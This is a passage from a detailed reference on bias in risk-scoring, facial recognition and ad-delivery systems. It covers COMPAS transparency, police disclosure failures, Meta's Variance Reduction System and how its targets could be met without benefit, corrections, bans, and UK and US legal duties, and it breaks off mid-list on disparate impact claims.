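A defendant who can check the answers on his form may still be unable to protect himself, contrary to what the court assumed. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was denied parole after a COMPAS assessment that contained what he said was a wrong answer about his conduct in prison. He noticed it only after the denial, and he could not get the decision changed because, without the weights, he could not show that the answer had affected his score.

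In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that keeping a tool's formula secret is a more pressing problem than the difference in error rates that ProPublica reported. Measures of fairness conflict, so the dispute over error rates has no agreed resolution, whereas any agency can choose a tool with a published formula. They consider it unfair in itself to make life-changing decisions with an error-prone system without a verifiable explanation. Publishing the formula also lets more people debate other kinds of fairness.

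Rudin and colleagues' evidence comes from an attempt to reconstruct COMPAS from the Broward County data. Northpointe's guide prints a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight, so the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line, but the line they form bends. The researchers estimate that each additional year lowers the raw score for general recidivism by 0.056 up to age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than White defendants with similar records, so Rudin and colleagues reject that conclusion. ProPublica's count of wrongly flagged defendants does not depend on the formula.

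They also found people with long or serious records and very low scores. One man whose history included cocaine trafficking and the aggravated battery of a pregnant woman had a score of 1, the lowest possible. As far as the guide reveals, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so Rudin and colleagues suspect that somebody entered his record wrongly or left it out. COMPAS collects 137 items, and they argue that even a 1 percent error rate would put mistakes on almost every form. That is somewhat overstated, because if the errors were independent, about three in four forms would contain at least one, and many of those errors would be in items the risk score doesn't use. The researchers also lacked the answers about work and drug use, so they cannot prove that any particular score was wrong, and only the developer could settle the question.

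Some critics of secret recidivism models concede that trade secrecy can reward a company for years of research. But they answer that academics have already published simple models that match COMPAS and cost the courts nothing.

The developer's researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, replied that the printed formula was an informal description and that reading it as the exact calculation was an error. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues asked whether practitioners and reporters might make the same error. Jackson and Mendoza may well be right, but their reply hardly helps the company, because it means a court cannot learn from the official guide how much a defendant's age affects the risk score.

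Still, openness does not solve every problem. Rudin and colleagues show that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Anyone could check that model, but it would still wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white defendants. Publishing a formula also does not prevent typing errors. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, open scoring system, and the man murdered a bystander after his release. An open formula does, however, let a lawyer or clerk recalculate the score in a minute. An agency buying a new risk tool has little reason to accept a secret one, but it still has to measure the errors by group.

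### Telling the regulator what the tests found

Police chiefs in Britain knew by September 2024 that their search software returned more false matches for Black and Asian people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of it about 14 months later, a week or so before the public did. The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this." The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

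The APCC (2025), an association of the commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, responded more sharply. Its members complained that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards and had not told the affected communities or leading figures in policing about known failures. They wrote that if nobody had come to harm, it was "more by luck than design," and called for independent tests before deployment.

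Even that may be too generous, because forces had failed to record some searches, and harm could have gone unnoticed.

In those 14 months the police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again. Before the chiefs lowered it, a regulator who knew of the results could have asked what the lost leads were worth. The police might have had reason to delay publication while they looked for a remedy, but that did not justify keeping the results from a regulator. An owner should report a serious gap between groups to its regulator as soon as it has the results, and publish them by a fixed date.

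An organization can publish how well a tool performs without publishing how it works. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* tests four years of the jail's scores for accuracy and reliability. The judge who sentenced Loomis in Wisconsin had no such study for that state.

### Explaining one result

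An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what that means in practice.

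The court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm is not enough. The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his summary of the ruling, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a complex formula or a full account of every step is not enough either, because the customer has to be able to check whether her data were accurate and lawfully used.

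If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. The Wisconsin court let Northpointe's claim of secrecy stand without seeing the weights.

This kind of explanation would have told Rodríguez what he needed to know, which was his score with the other answer. The developer could have calculated that without revealing any weights. But a company can also choose an explanation that is true but useless. It could tell a 25-year-old man that he would have scored lower at 51, rather than how he would have scored without a wrong entry in his arrest record, which he could have corrected. The person judged should therefore be able to name the item he disputes and get the result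 with that item changed.

Explanations of ads have a more basic weakness, which is that they reach only the people who saw the ad. Instagram's also leave out the platform's own prediction, but even a complete explanation would have this limit. In the invented auction, a man shown the job ad could learn from a complete explanation that he would have seen the shoe ad if his account had listed him as a woman. The women who missed the job ad would learn nothing, and their loss shows up only in figures for the whole audience.

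### Ad libraries and researchers' access

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable library of their ads. Each entry must show the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Meta's library also breaks down an ad's EU audience by age and gender, so anyone can look up a real job ad and see whether it reached mostly men. Auditors once had to buy ads to find this out.

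A library cannot show why an ad's audience is lopsided, because only the platform has data on the bids and predictions that produced it. The act therefore lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, including discrimination. They apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. A platform can object that a request endangers trade secrets or security, but it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers could use this data to test whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of seeing an ad, which paired-ad audits cannot do. In the United States, even the official reviewer of Meta's settlement with the Justice Department got only limited data.

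Early enforcement concerned public data and the ad libraries. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That December it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. The fine covered X's ad library, which left out information such as the content of ads and who had paid for them, as well as X's obstruction of researchers and its misleading blue check marks. On the same day TikTok made binding commitments to show complete ads, the advertisers' targeting choices, and viewers' gender and age group. These decisions concerned records needed to check whether a platform had delivered ads unfairly, but none dealt with whether one had.

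### Gaming, secrets, privacy and useless disclosure

Owners often object that people will manipulate a system once they understand it, but how far they can depends on the inputs. A defendant cannot change his age or his past arrests, but he can lie about his friends or how hard it is to find work. Rudin and colleagues note that criminal records are less open to manipulation than survey answers, which is a reason to build scores on records, not to hide the formula. Manipulation is no reason to withhold the threshold of a police face search, which the Home Office has refused to publish, because a thief can cover his face whatever the threshold is. It is a stronger reason for ad platforms to withhold their exact ranking method, which fraudulent advertisers could exploit, so those details should go only to regulators and approved researchers.

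Trade secrets deserve some protection, and courts already have ways to provide it. New Jersey judges can examine material privately or restrict what the defense may do with it, and in Europe a regulator or court weighs a trade secret claim, so the company does not decide alone in either place. New Jersey Monitor reports that some face recognition companies make police sign non-disclosure agreements. A police force should refuse any clause that would stop it from answering a court, and it has the most power to refuse before it buys.

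Privacy is the best reason to keep some records from the public. The list of candidates in the Miles case contained photos of people whose only connection with a murder was that they resembled a man on Instagram. Miles's lawyer needs those photos, but newspapers don't. Researchers can usually work with totals if the owner merges small groups instead of hiding them, as LinkedIn does.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure often changes nothing. Arteaga won the right to information that the prosecutors could not deliver, and judges in Wisconsin get warnings they cannot apply. To make a difference, disclosure has to arrive before the decision is made, reach someone with the skill to use it, and have a consequence if it is not provided. Police could meet the first condition by automatically sending the defense the basic facts of a face search when they bring charges. To meet the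 last, a court could exclude a lineup identification when the prosecution cannot explain the search that led to it. That would sometimes exclude a correct identification, and the judges in Arteaga's case declined to go so far. In the Miles case, the Supreme Court left the remedy to the trial judge.

The table sets out a reasonable division for the three kinds of system.

| | Person judged | Decision-maker | Regulator or court | Researchers and the public |
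|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Notice while the decision can still change, and with any criminal charge | Product, version and threshold behind the output | A log of every use | A list of systems in use and how often |
| Method | The inputs, with a chance to correct them, and the formula of a risk score | What the output predicts, for whom and over what period | Everything, including code, in confidence if necessary | The formula of a risk score; for other systems, a description of the method and training data |
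| Performance | Error rates at the threshold used, by group | The same, with known weaknesses such as poor pictures | Full results as soon as the owner has them | Counts by group at several thresholds; for ads, the audience by age and gender |
| Reasons for one result | The data used and the result with a disputed item changed; for a face search, the picture, edits and candidate list | The same | Individual files, and any explanation withheld as a trade secret | Totals only; internal ad data for approved researchers |

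## Correcting a biased system and checking the correction

Companies and public agencies that found their systems treated groups unequally have retrained them, removed some of their inputs, adjusted their outputs or stopped using them. Some corrections worked well, but others met an official target while doing little for the people they were meant to help.

### Retraining after a public test

Retraining gives a model more or better examples to learn from. It suits facial recognition because a developer can collect more pictures of the people the software gets wrong.

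In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test, which had named three companies whose programs often misclassified women with darker skin. They also tested two more companies. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First test, 2017 | Retest, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
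| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions by the time of the retest. Amazon and Kairos performed about as well as the named companies had a year earlier, which suggests that public naming pushed companies to act. This evidence is indirect, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may also have improved from a worse start. The retest also used the same photographs of members of parliament as the first test, so a company could have tuned its program to similar pictures.

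When retraining works, it is the best of the four responses, because no group has to lose anything. The replacement software for the British police narrowed the gaps in false matches without missing more people. Retraining is much less promising for recidivism tools, because more arrest records from the same police forces would contain the same distortions.

### Removing inputs

The obvious way to stop a system from using sex or race is to delete them from its data. Facebook tried this with a tool for finding new customers. An advertiser uploaded a list of people, such as its current employees, and the tool built a "Lookalike" audience of users who resembled them. If the employees were mostly men, the audience was too. In 2019 Facebook settled several discrimination lawsuits and promised to stop considering protected categories when it built these audiences for housing, job and credit ads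 (Fortune, 2019). It called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both tools. They found that the demographic bias persisted in the new one, according to Imana and colleagues.

Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of men and 20 percent of women on a platform follow pages about cars. Most of an employer's staff follow them too, so the software looks for other people who do. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it finds 600 men and 200 women. The audience is 75 percent male, although the software never used anyone's sex. Removing car pages from the software's data would help only until it found another interest that differs between men and women, and a large platform records thousands of such interests.

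Meta has since acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when the advertiser cannot target by gender, age or ZIP code. It had stopped using Special Ad Audiences by January 2023.

Removing an input can also hurt the group the removal was meant to protect. COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward County. A tool that ignored sex would probably do the same, because women reoffend less often than men with the same record.

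### Four years of repairs to a federal prison tool

The US Justice Department has tried several corrections to PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a recidivism tool that scores federal prisoners under the First Step Act. This 2018 law lets many of them earn credits toward home confinement or earlier release. In general, only prisoners rated minimum or low risk can use the credits, so a wrongly high score can keep someone in prison longer.

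The department published the tool in July 2019, and critics warned that some of its inputs would increase racial disparities. In January 2020 the department removed two of these inputs, the person's age at first arrest or conviction and whether the person had reported to prison voluntarily. Only someone whom a judge has left free until then can report voluntarily.

The disparities remained. An official review published in December 2021 found that the general recidivism scale overstated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White ones, while the violence scale understated the risk of some minority groups. The review also found scoring mistakes. NPR reported the following month that about 14,000 prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category.

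In 2022 the department introduced a corrected version and moved the cutoffs between risk categories, expecting more Black and Hispanic men to qualify as minimum or low risk. But moving a cutoff changes only who qualifies, not the risk associated with each score. If Black prisoners who score 30 are a lower risk than White prisoners with the same score, that remains true after the cutoff moves from 28 to 32. The next official review, published in 2023, again found that the predictions' accuracy differed by race and ethnicity.

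This record is discouraging, but it is public because the First Step Act requires the government to review the tool every year, whereas no such law covered COMPAS.

### The settlement over Meta's housing ads

The most ambitious attempt to adjust a system's outputs began with a lawsuit. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads, partly by using traits such as race and sex to predict which users would find an ad relevant. The two sides filed a settlement the same day, in which Meta denies any wrongdoing (Justice Department, 2022).

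Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum at the time according to *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Justice Department's summary of the case. That sum is trivial for Meta, and the important part of the settlement was the company's promise to build software that would bring the audience for each housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser had asked for. If the government had found the software inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the Justice Department would have taken the case to trial.

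Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System and launched it for US housing ads in January 2023. The company's own *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that Meta extended the system to job and credit ads that October, although the settlement did not require it.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

For each group, the system compares an eligible ratio with a delivery ratio. The eligible ratio describes the people who could have seen the ad, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It is the group's share of all ad impressions shown to those users in that period. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions of the ad itself.

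Suppose an apartment ad targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Over the past month, the men saw 40,000 ads of all kinds and the women saw 60,000. The eligible ratios are 40 percent for men and 60 percent for women because people who use the platform more count for more.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

If the apartment ad's impressions go 55 percent to men and 45 percent to women, each group is 15 points from its eligible ratio. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 15 percent, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from men to women to match the eligible ratios. For race, the formula adds up the differences for four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

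Users tell Meta their gender but not their race, so the company estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes with a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Meta also adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy.

While the ad runs, the system keeps measuring the variance and tries to reduce it by changing the ad's bids with a multiplier in the formula for total value. The part of the software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past ads which change is likely to reduce the variance.

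In the invented auction from the start of this reference, the job ad was worth 3 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman, and the shoe ad was worth 2 cents for either. If the system multiplies the job ad's bid for women by 2.5, its bid counts as 2.5 cents and beats the shoe ad, so women see the job ad. The job advertiser has to pay about 2 cents each time to outbid the shoe ad, and 1 woman in 100 clicks, so each click from a woman costs about $2, though the advertiser had offered $1.

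The system could also multiply the bid for men by 0.6. The job ad would then be worth 1.8 cents for men and would lose to the shoe ad. Nobody would see the job ad, so men and women would be treated equally.

### The targets and the official review

The settlement's coverage targets require only a certain percentage of housing ads to have a variance at or below 10 percent or 5 percent. A Justice Department letter to the court (2023) shows that the targets rose in three stages during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share that had to be within 10 percent by sex rose from 82.6 percent to 91.7 percent.

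A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Variance | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, ads with at least 300 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
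| Race, within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target. Guidehouse's recalculated figures matched the company's exactly, but both were calculated from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match doesn't verify the totals themselves.

Guidehouse checked whether Meta's methods could have made the results look better than they were. The random noise pushes some ads across the 10 percent line in each direction, so if more ads lay just above the line than just below it, the noise would help more ads pass than it made fail. Guidehouse found more ads just below the line, so the noise had not helped Meta in this way. The firm also found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group, and that some samples of the eligible audience were smaller than planned. It concluded that none of these issues could have changed the outcome.

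When the parties agreed on the targets, the Justice Department said that Meta would have to provide any information needed to verify compliance. But according to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer got totals for each ad and no access to Meta's internal data. It ran no test ads and received no information on costs. Meta also proposed and paid the reviewing firm, though the government had to approve the choice. The review is good evidence that Meta did the required arithmetic correctly, but it is little evidence of whether the underlying counts were right or whether anyone was better off.

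### An outside test of the correction

In their own test, published in 2025, Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ad method by running the same ad twice, once with the Variance Reduction System on and once with it off. They turned the system on by labeling the ad as a housing ad. Leaving the label off real housing ads would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and financial services instead.

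Testing six ads for both race and gender with three separate audiences gave 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received at least 1,100 impressions.

The correction worked by the settlement's measure. It reduced the racial variance from above 10 percent in all 18 tests of race to below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 ads were already within 5 percent.

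The researchers did not know the true eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected ads, which meant those ads were almost bound to look close to the target. The change in who saw the ads is stronger evidence. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the hair product ad's impressions without the system, and 43 or 44 percent in all three audiences with it.

On average, ads with the corrective system on reached 9.82 percent fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02 percent more. These are nearly the same finding, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11 percent. The two versions of each ad ran on different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, but rival advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. Repeating each test three times reduces this problem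 but doesn't remove it.

The researchers also labeled the hair product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Black users then received 55 to 60 percent of the impressions, much closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result, and the variance stayed above 10 percent. Meta had said it extended the same system to job and credit ads, but no coverage targets applied to them. The test used only one ad, which wasn't for a job, so it can't show how Meta delivers job ads in general. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a correction works wherever a company says it has installed it.

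### Meeting the target without helping anyone

Meta's technical paper, Mashayekhi (2023), observes that even experts have struggled to say what fairness should mean in a particular context. The settlement set a numerical target, and Imana and colleagues looked for ways a company could meet it without improving anyone's chances.

The formula counts impressions rather than people. If a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half of the impressions. If they also each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, although the ad has reached 100 times as many men as women. Counting the people reached would fix this, and Meta already reports that number to advertisers.

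The race target lets 19 percent of ads exceed the 10 percent limit, and Meta may choose which. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much toward coverage as one with a million, so Meta could meet the target while leaving out its largest ads. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter from about 33,000 US political ads, for which Meta publishes impression figures. Leaving out a random 19 percent of these ads would exempt 19 percent of the impressions from the correction, while leaving out the largest 19 percent would exempt 78.9 percent. At the stricter 5 percent limit, which 39 percent of ads may exceed, the largest 39 percent account for 90.3 percent of the impressions.

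There is no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse found slightly higher coverage among ads with over 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. This is mildly reassuring, but an ad with 1,000 impressions is still tiny. Guidehouse could have settled the question by reporting coverage separately for the largest ads.

**Leveling down.** A company can reduce a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, each of whom sees it once, and the eligible ratios are equal. Three different corrections would bring the variance to zero.

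| | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Show it to fewer men | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Show it to women instead of some men | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Show it to more women | 600 | 600 | 0% |

Under the settlement, all three count as equally good. In four of the six comparisons in the tests of the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad once the system was on, which is something like the first outcome. In a fifth, one group saw much less of the ad, without a matching gain for the other.

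A limit on variance can also miss the complete exclusion of a small group. In a town where Black users make up 4 percent of the eligible ratio, a platform could show a housing ad to none of them and give their impressions to White users. The variance would be ½ × (0.04 + 0.04), or 4 percent, which meets even the stricter limit.

The variance measure can miss combinations of groups in the same way. If half the eligible audience is Black and half is female, an ad shown only to White men and Black women, in equal numbers, has no variance by race or by sex, even though no Black men or White women see it. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the civil rights group Upturn based on the same audit, Ebadolahi (2025) criticizes the system for ignoring such combinations, as well as disability and national origin. Meta had promised in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*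 (2022) to look at age too, but the coverage targets include only sex and race.

Defenders of the settlement can fairly reply that it was the first of its kind and that a rough target was better than none. The racial gaps in the audiences did shrink, and a company that has to report a number every four months can't ignore the problem. But the settlement could have forbidden leveling down with one more condition, that correcting an ad must not reduce the number of people in any group who see it.

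### A simpler correction

The losses in reach are harder to accept because a much cruder correction can avoid at least some of them. Imana and colleagues divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and let the ordinary delivery software run each one. In 36 further comparisons, this method nearly always reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money.

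This is probably because a separate budget for women stops the software from spending women's share on men, without requiring unusually high bids for particular users.

The researchers don't offer budget splitting as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as more groups are added. Most advertisers couldn't split their budgets this way themselves, because they don't know their customers' race and Meta doesn't let them target job or housing ads by gender. Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes, but it would then be deliberately sorting users by race, even if only to treat them equally, and its current design seems intended to avoid that. Still, the comparison shows that much of the cost came from Meta's design rather than from fairness.

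Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit ads. Whether a woman sees ads for driving jobs would then no longer depend on what the software infers about women. But many users never change their settings, so this option could only supplement a correction that works by default.

### When the court's oversight ran out

The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened to the system after that date. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, and the latest covers ads that ran up to August 2024.

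Meta has kept its rules for advertisers in some form since the deadline. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still required advertisers to label housing, job and financial ads and kept the limits on targeting. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded that the related help page was still online in late August. But these limits do not restrict delivery, and the rules do not mention the Variance Reduction System.

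Anyone with an advertising account could check whether Meta has switched the system off or weakened it. The 36 pairs of ads in the 2025 audit cost about $1,440, so running three pairs of the hair product ad, with and without the housing label, would cost about $120. If the two versions now reached similar audiences, that would suggest Meta had done one or the other.

### Stopping

Some systems are not worth correcting, or should at least be taken out of use while they are corrected. The US drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it and had filled its database with poor-quality pictures. Over five days, one picture set off more than 900 alerts in over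 130 stores. Employees followed customers, told them to leave or called the police. False matches were more common in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods.

In December 2023 the commission's order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any software developed from them. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The order therefore did nothing for the customers guards had already thrown out, but it was a warning to other shops that they could lose the right to use facial recognition if they used an untested system.

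An owner can also pause a system voluntarily, as Essex Police did with its live facial recognition cameras after it identified potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, the national police chiefs went back to the lower threshold for database searches. A force loses leads during a pause, but it also has a reason to finish its tests quickly. The ICO wants every force to test routinely for unfair results, including those caused by the makeup of a watchlist, which better software would not fix.

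Several US cities have gone further and banned their police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, including San Francisco in 2019 and Boston in 2020. New Orleans and Virginia later loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia almost entirely prohibited local police from using it in 2021, then permitted it a year later, provided the software finds at least 98 percent of true matches in a NIST test and its accuracy varies little between demographic groups.

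The first part of Virginia's standard tests for missed matches, which is the wrong error. At a threshold of 0.8, the old British police software found nearly everyone in every ethnic group, but its false match rates differed widely between groups. Only the second part of the standard could rule out such software, and the law doesn't say how much variation is too much.

One argument against bans is that they give up benefits such as arrests for violent crimes that police might not otherwise have solved. A ban also treats the best software like the worst. And it can lead officers to ask other police forces to run searches for them, which are harder to audit than searches in a force's own log. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had restrictions, had done this.

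Supporters of bans answer that rules on careful use have a poor record, as Robert Dillon's arrest shows. A total ban is easier to enforce, because any search violates it. Many supporters also object to the tracking of people in public places, and for them more accurate software makes things worse. If bias is the only objection, a pause that ends when the software passes a specified test addresses it as well as a ban does, with fewer drawbacks. Passing a test does not address the objection to surveillance.

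### How to check a correction

An agency or company that has corrected a system should test it again as if it were new. The cases above suggest what the test needs to cover.

- **New people.** The tester uses pictures, records or audiences that the developer hasn't seen, and repeats the measure that revealed the original gap.
- **Numbers before and after, for each group.** A smaller gap is good news only if the worse-served group gained. For an ad, that means the number of women who saw it, not just their share.
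- **The largest uses.** Results for the biggest ads, the busiest police forces or the longest sentences belong in separate rows, because an average over all cases can hide them.
- **Groups outside the target.** These include combinations such as Black women, and any group small enough to vanish from a total.
- **Every product that claims the correction.** Housing ads passed in 2025 when job and credit ads did not.
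- **A simple alternative.** If dividing a budget into four does better than a complex system, the owner should have to explain why it prefers the complex one.
- **Independent access.** The tester can run its own cases and does not rely on totals from the owner.
- **A date for the next test.** The owner repeats the test after every major update and at least once a year, and names in advance who will do it once a court or regulator stops asking.

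## Meeting the legal duties

The law requires some testing, though it did not require most of the tests described so far. It also forbids some unequal results, restricts decisions made without a person, and bans a few uses. The duties depend on where the system runs and who runs it. In 2025 and 2026, the US government largely stopped enforcing one of the main duties, the EU postponed many others, and the UK announced new ones that Parliament has not yet passed.

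### The duty to find out

The clearest ruling that an owner must look for bias is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. Ed Bridges was there both times and took the force to court. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

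Bridges won partly because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. He also won under the public sector equality duty, a British law that requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. He complained that the police had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was.

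A lower court had dismissed this complaint because nobody had firm evidence of bias. The appeal judges said this "put the cart before the horse," since the duty exists to stop a public body from overlooking such evidence. A body that lacks the information must take reasonable steps to get it. It cannot delegate the duty, which applies during trials and for as long as the system is in use.

The police answered that no one was stopped unless two people, including at least one officer, had decided to act on the match. The judges found that this was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers and because the force learned nothing about the software from the check.

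The force also relied on one officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. He classed 98 percent of the correctly matched people and 98.5 percent of the wrongly matched ones as "white north European," and concluded that he had seen no bias. But he did not know who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert. His figures imply about three false alerts for people of other ethnicities. Their false positive rate would be about one and a half times the rate for White people if they made up 1 percent of the crowd, but only about an eighth of it if they made up 10 percent.

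The force could not have recovered the missing figures, because it deleted the faces of unmatched passers-by almost immediately to protect their privacy. It could have tested the software on volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory later did with the software for the national database.

The manufacturer, NEC, said that it had trained the software on a wide range of ethnicities and roughly equal numbers of men and women, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable but ruled that it did not relieve the police of their duty. The police could have measured error rates by group without knowing the makeup of the training data, as NIST does, although Bridges's expert witness thought they needed to know it. The force broke the law by not checking, though the software might have passed such a test. In NIST's 2019 study, NEC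 was one of the few developers whose search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives.

### What the British duty leaves out

A police force that applied the ruling to database searches could have known about the old software's false matches well before police chiefs learned of them. But the duty governs only how a public body decides. Once the body has rigorously considered the effect on each group, it may choose how much weight to give that effect. The chiefs already had the test results when they lowered the threshold again. They may have breached the duty if they counted the lost leads without asking how many were useful, but the duty did not oblige them to keep the higher threshold.

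It does not bind private companies, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition* points out. A British shop that used untested software, as Rite Aid did, would instead be judged under other laws, such as data protection law.

The government now plans a more specific duty. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, promises that any facial recognition technology used by law enforcement "must be rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog would monitor the police and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would write a legal code of practice for the police and a separate one for businesses.

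These plans are not yet law. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed them in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but he was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill to reach Parliament. He asked who would decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, how anyone would enforce the code for businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

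In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues called for an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance, and only with certified technology. They wanted unauthorized use to be a crime. They also argued that merely asking private organizations to take account of the rules would create a two-tier system.

Advance approval would slow the police down, but an injunction comes only after a force has been using a system for some time. If the approval specified a threshold, police chiefs would have to ask the regulator before lowering it a month after raising it.

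The Home Office says that forces can start using the replacement for the old database software in 2027, later than it had expected. It describes the new algorithm as "without bias," but the laboratory's results support that claim only within a certain range of thresholds.

The United States has no general duty like the one in *Bridges*. The First Step Act is a rare exception, requiring a yearly review of the federal prison tool.

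### How a disparate impact claim works

In the United States, the main legal route for challenging an unequal result is a disparate impact claim, which does not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognized such claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress added them to Title VII, the law against employment discrimination, in 1991. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that they have also been recognized in housing and credit.

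*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps in employment cases. Housing cases follow a similar pattern, so the example below uses invented numbers to apply the steps to a landlord who screens tenants with software.

1. **Show the effect.** The applicants show a significant gap and trace it to a specific practice. The landlord's software rejects 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of 1,000 White applicants.
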